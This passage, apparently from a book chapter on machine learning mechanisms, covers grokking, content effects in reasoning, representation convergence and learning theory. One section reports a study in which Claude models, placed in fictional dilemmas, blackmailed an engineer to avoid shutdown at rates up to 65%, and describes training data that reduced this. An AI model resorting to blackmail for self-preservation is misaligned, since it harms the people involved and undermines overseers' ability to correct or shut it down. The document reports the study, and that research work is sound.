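People may reason less abstractly than these comparisons assume. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder, and the intended answer is colder.

People answered 71% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, got 61% right. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and the strength of Gemma's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both also did better on questions about a person standing north of a city than on questions about one standing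 north of a painting.

Inattention doesn't explain the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answers.

Changing one irrelevant word could have a large effect. 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Those who got the stew question wrong may not have been reasoning badly, since someone who turns on a stove with stew nearby probably means to heat it. But they were still relying on what they knew about stew and stoves rather than applying a rule that covers any food, which supports the researchers' main claim.

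The researchers then looked for the parts of the models responsible for the resemblance. They made some changes to each problem that should alter the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others that shouldn't, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They copied the activity of one attention head at a time between versions and found that some heads responded mainly to the abstract relation and others mainly to the content.

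Removing the content-sensitive heads greatly reduced the match between the model's answers and people's. Removing the abstract heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. So although the models represent abstract relations, their resemblance to people comes mostly from their sensitivity to content. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, because the details matter in most real situations.

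The evidence about mechanisms comes only from the models. Removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance. And a model that has learned to predict people's writing is likely to reproduce some of their errors, as Yudkowsky's actress does, whatever mechanism it uses. The study does weaken the common argument that models can't really be reasoning because irrelevant details change their answers, since the same details change people's answers too.

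More capable models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, largely because they avoided mistakes that people often make. The researchers couldn't examine these models' internals, so it is unclear whether the models use more abstract rules or better pattern matching.

### Easy answers and probable answers

Some errors of language models are much harder to find in people, and the training task predicts them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that a system trained to predict the next word should be influenced by the probability of words even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. (Autoregression is another name for predicting each word from those before it.)

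One of their tasks is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but people rarely use it. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
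|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Put a reversed list of words in order | 97% | 53% |
| The answer | Move each "a", "an" or "the" before the previous word | 83% | 2% |
| The input | Write a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The last row compares the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with a rare one. GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers with at least 50% accuracy for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and with below 3% accuracy for every other shift. A person who decodes a shift of 13 by counting back 13 letters could decode a shift of 12 just as well by counting back 12.

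McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable answers with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as English text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. When a model decodes imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for some wrong answers, so the second affects how likely the model is to give them.

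In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message that said some people's "names were chanted for security reasons", and it wrote "changed", which differs from "chanted" by one letter. If, for example, the model's decoding alone made "chanted" 20 times as likely as "changed", but the sentence with "changed" was 100 times as probable in English, the wrong answer would be 5 times as likely overall. With a rare shift of 10, GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, and it once produced "To be or not to be" for a sentence about a university professor.

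*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o, a later model, with meaningless strings of letters. Given "udnler coptzh" and a shift of 3, the model answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be the meaningless "rakibo", and the model gave an English word instead.

People sometimes do this too. A proofreader can easily read "changed" where the page says "chanted". A model's dependence on how common a task is in web text seems less human, at least compared with someone who knows the rule.

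Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, which should help with tasks like these. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models and was about equally accurate on common and rare versions of most tasks. But its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

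On harder problems, o1 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones again. When every word in a list began with the letter i, it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probable text may be easier for the model to generate at each step, or that the model may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

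The preview of o1 dates from September 2024, and current models would probably get nearly all of these problems right. That alone wouldn't show that the effect has gone. When o1 formed words from the first letters of other words, it was right 100% of the time, compared with 99.9% when it used the second letters, a much rarer task. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second task.

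## Why training settles on one mechanism among many

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It displayed 15 at a time, and a visitor chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network drew each picture by taking in the position of a pixel and outputting its colour, repeating this for every pixel. Breeding altered the network's weights and sometimes added units. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. They found butterflies, cars and a skull.

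Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used the skull to compare two networks with the same outputs. They rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without altering its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to output the same colours by gradient descent. The two skulls look identical at every pixel, so no test of the outputs would tell the networks apart.

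The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. The picture remained a skull and usually stayed symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke the symmetry. The activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as an image. In the Picbreeder network, these images were symmetrical from the early layers, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the images were irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull matched only in the final output.

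Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, here for the left and right sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and they suspect that the order of learning matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. They also cite a 2011 experiment that gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm a fixed picture to reproduce. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent.

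### From one skull to a language model

The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues combined its units in other ways and when they changed many weights together in random directions. They ran these checks because the network might have looked disordered only in the wrong coordinates, as the networks for modular multiplication did.

The result is harder to extend to large models. The training data contained only one skull, so nothing in them showed that a mouth can open while the eyes stay still. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on millions of skulls might learn this. Their evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for stationery and animals, or one mechanism that the wording disturbed. GPT-4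 no longer makes the mistake, but its correct answers don't show whether its representation is any less fractured.

Kumar and colleagues also cite two mechanisms described earlier. Othello-GPT's local rules fit their hypothesis well, since the network needs separate neurons for the same capture on different parts of the board. Claude's method for addition fits less well, because it reuses the same features in very different texts, and a fractured network would lack that kind of reuse.

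Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, find the evidence on large models mixed. The orderly curves that language models use for counts, weekdays and colours suggest good representations. But they also cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when prompts were changed in ways that kept their meaning. They suggest that a model may have regular representations of topics that are common in its training data and fractured representations of rare ones.

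### Large logits from small weights

Grokking lets researchers watch one mechanism replace another while the training data stay the same. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to how large each circuit's weights have to be. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

After a network gets every training example right, training can still lower the cross-entropy by raising the right answer's logit, which favours larger weights. Weight decay favours smaller weights because it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares.

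Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 gives the right answer a logit of 10 and every other answer a logit of 0, so its cross-entropy is about 0.005. Suppose also that a rotation circuit can produce these logits with squared weights that add up to 200, however many examples there are, while the total for a memorising circuit grows by 0.2 with each example.

| Training examples | Squared weights, memorising | Squared weights, rotation |
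|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 3,800 | 760 | 200 |

With 3,800 examples, rotation has a much smaller weight penalty, and the network can reach it gradually. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so the sum of a circuit's squared weights grows in proportion to its logit. If each circuit contributes a logit of 5, the squared weights add up to 380 + 100 = 480. The penalty therefore falls steadily from 760 to 200 as rotation takes over, while the cross-entropy on the training examples stays the same.

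The delay occurs because the general circuit is slower to learn. When Varma and colleagues made both circuits equally fast to learn in a simplified simulation, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

Varma and colleagues used their explanation to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In the example, memorising is more efficient below 1,000 training examples, so a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its original data, even though it already answers all of those examples correctly. They observed this and called it ungrokking. The second effect occurs near the critical number of examples, where the two circuits can coexist. One network there settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

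Forces other than weight decay can also favour a general circuit. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Sheppard and colleagues' networks did after much longer training. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97, with eight runs for each setting. The median run needed 98,000 steps to grok with weight decay and 1,255,000 without it.

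They then added a second network that tried to compress and reconstruct the transformer's activity, and penalised the transformer when the reconstruction was poor. This favours activity that follows a regular pattern. In the fastest version, the median fell to 8,000 steps with weight decay and 11,000 without it, though two of the eight runs without weight decay did not grok within the time allowed.

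### Simple outputs and simple mechanisms

Networks tend to learn simple functions even when training doesn't penalize complexity. In one example of this simplicity bias, reported by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues in 2019, networks trained on a mixture of sine waves learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. A network trained on a few scattered points will therefore usually learn a smooth curve through them, although countless jagged curves also fit.

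Whether a wave counts as low-frequency depends on how the network receives its inputs. The modular-addition networks received arbitrary symbols, and renumbering those symbols can turn a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 14 without changing anything for the network. The low-frequency bias therefore can't explain why one network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its random starting weights are a more likely reason.

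A simple output can also come from a complicated mechanism. The trained skull network drew the same smooth, nearly symmetrical picture as the Picbreeder network, but many of its hidden units varied rapidly and irregularly across the image. The most compact mechanism wouldn't necessarily be the most useful, either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest encoding of one skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

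### Building in a geometry

Designers can also favour a mechanism through the architecture. For example, constant attention led networks to learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed the delay in grokking by constraining the residual stream. Yildirim rescaled the list of numbers at each position to length 1 after every step, so the network could store information only in the list's direction. Yildirim also limited the size of the logits.

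Training and test accuracy then rose together from the start on addition and multiplication modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training. These networks still used waves. Giving equal attention to every token, without the constraint on length, also removed the delay in test accuracy.

With the constraint on length, networks trained on the task of rearranging five objects fitted the training pairs perfectly, but no run generalised in the time allowed. This makes sense if networks solve that task by sorting rearrangements into cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because a geometry that suits rotation has no obvious advantage there.

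Yildirim suggests that freedom to vary the length lets networks form fragmented solutions that rely heavily on memorisation, and gives the Pizza algorithm as an example. The experiment with equal attention makes this explanation doubtful, because Zhong and colleagues obtained the Pizza algorithm by making the same change, and their network generalised perfectly.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

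If tasks, data and simplicity restrict the possibilities enough, capable networks might all develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening, even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

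To compare two networks, they take each picture in a set and list its nearest neighbours, the k other pictures that each network represents most similarly to it. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one network and a wolf, a cat and a sheep in the other, the score for the dog is 2/3. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model pictures from Wikipedia articles and the language model the captions.

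Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The score is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, so the models disagreed about 84% of the neighbours. A score of 0.16 is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

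In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," Huh et al. give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. Simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks, narrows the choice further.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. The proof covers networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. In such a network, the similarity between observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

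log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose that two events each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 4%. If they were independent, they would occur together with a probability of 1%. The ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. If captions recorded every event in the pictures, counting captions would give the same number as counting pictures, so a network trained on captions and one trained on pictures would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture. More detailed captions did raise the match between real models, as this argument would suggest.

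The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, makes a similar prediction about concepts. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. Wentworth expects many kinds of learning system, both human and artificial, to find such summaries because the world makes them useful. Two systems could share these concepts and still calculate with them differently. For example, the networks that predicted orbits from a long history encoded the size and shape of the ellipse, which astronomers also use, without needing to compute the force.

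### How much of the convergence is real

Part of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. First, some measures give even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of values in each representation. Second, researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

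Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then measuring similarity again. After they corrected for the scores that shuffled data can produce, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare whole arrangements. Networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The team proposes a more limited "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

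Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when applied to the best match over many layers. They conclude that it is still an open question whether whole arrangements converge. Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which uses neighbours, holds either way.

Other critics have asked how detailed the agreement is. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agree about broad classes almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less about the order of similarity within a class. For example, both may group dogs together but disagree about which dogs are most alike. The neighbour score also fell as the researchers added more items, because each item then had more close competitors. *Where Does Alignment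 Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that more capable recent models still match better when the captions are clean and informative, but the match between vision and language stayed well below the match between models of the same kind.

Researchers also disagree about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that shared correlations don't establish that two models represent the same reality, and argues for studying how each model uses its representations. Similarly, a probe can detect information in a model's representations, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

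### Similar networks that predict badly

Huh and colleagues expect representations to become more alike as networks improve, but Umar and Laio (2026) found that similarity does not always increase with accuracy. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, they trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and compared their representations.

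The simplest version can be solved exactly. The target is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise, and the network has two layers with no activation function. Let α be the number of training examples divided by d, and S the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The correlation between the two networks' representations is then

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1, and

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1.

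The table applies this to a task with equal amounts of signal and noise (S = 1). The error column comes from the standard formula for this kind of network and leaves out the noise that no network could predict. A network that always output zero would have an error of 1.

| Examples per input (α) | Correlation between networks | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
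| 0.9 | 0.08 | 9.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 examples per input more than triples the correlation but makes the predictions worse. The networks with 0.1 and 2 examples per input have almost the same error, although the correlation is ten times as high with 2. The error peaks and the correlation dips near α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including its noise. Umar and Laio found the same general pattern in networks with activation functions and on real data.

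*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports the opposite relation among vision models. Those that generalised better were more like one another and more like the human visual cortex. The two results may be compatible, since similarity and accuracy also increase together in the lower rows of the table, where data are plentiful.

### How far designers can steer

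The designers of a large model rarely know which mechanism they want, but they often know how the model should behave in new situations. They can try to influence that behaviour through the training data, much as adding human similarity judgements to the training target changed how vision models grouped objects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of data on Anthropic's older Claude models. Their main test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

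Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried responses that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, and finally conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
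| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least and needed the fewest tokens. The model trained on them also scored best overall in a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in other automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

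This resembles the network trained only on sums up to 9. Many rules produce good behaviour in a set of similar dilemmas, including a narrow rule about stories of that type. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour may rule out more of these rules. The quality of the responses also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

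Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the usual alignment training, in which they trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour. Two models given the same alignment training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

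These methods have not made models generalise reliably. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, it still resorted to blackmail 19% of the time, down from 65%. They expect more documents of this kind to lower the rate further. Even when the trained behaviour generalises, more than one internal mechanism could produce it.

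### A mechanics of learning

Designers currently find out how a kind of training data affects a network mostly by trying it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory able to replace some of this trial and error is beginning to form. The paper calls it learning mechanics, by analogy with the physics of moving objects. In this analogy, the network's parameters move through a space of possible settings, and gradients act as forces. Researchers already know the equations of motion exactly, because they wrote the update rule, and they can record every weight at every step. Prediction is still hard because the network has so many interacting parts and real data is complex.

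Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of progress:

- **Solvable cases.** Some simple networks, such as the linear ones that Umar and Laio studied, have exact solutions.
- **Limits.** The mathematics becomes easier for networks of infinite width or depth, and the results help to explain finite ones.
- **Empirical laws.** Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as engineers add data, parameters and computation.
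- **Training settings.** Theory can separate the effects of some settings, such as the step size, from the rest of training.
- **Common behaviour.** Different networks show similar biases and representations, which gives the theory something general to explain.

Engineers already use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget, and they can choose some settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. These predictions concern coarse quantities, such as the average loss. The two skull networks have the same loss, so even a perfect prediction of the loss would not distinguish them.

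Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Researchers often know the mechanism best in those cases. For modular addition, Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the training data only after others had found them inside a network. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability will support each other, as physics and biology do. No current theory would have predicted from Claude's architecture and training text that it would add 36 and 59 by two parallel paths.
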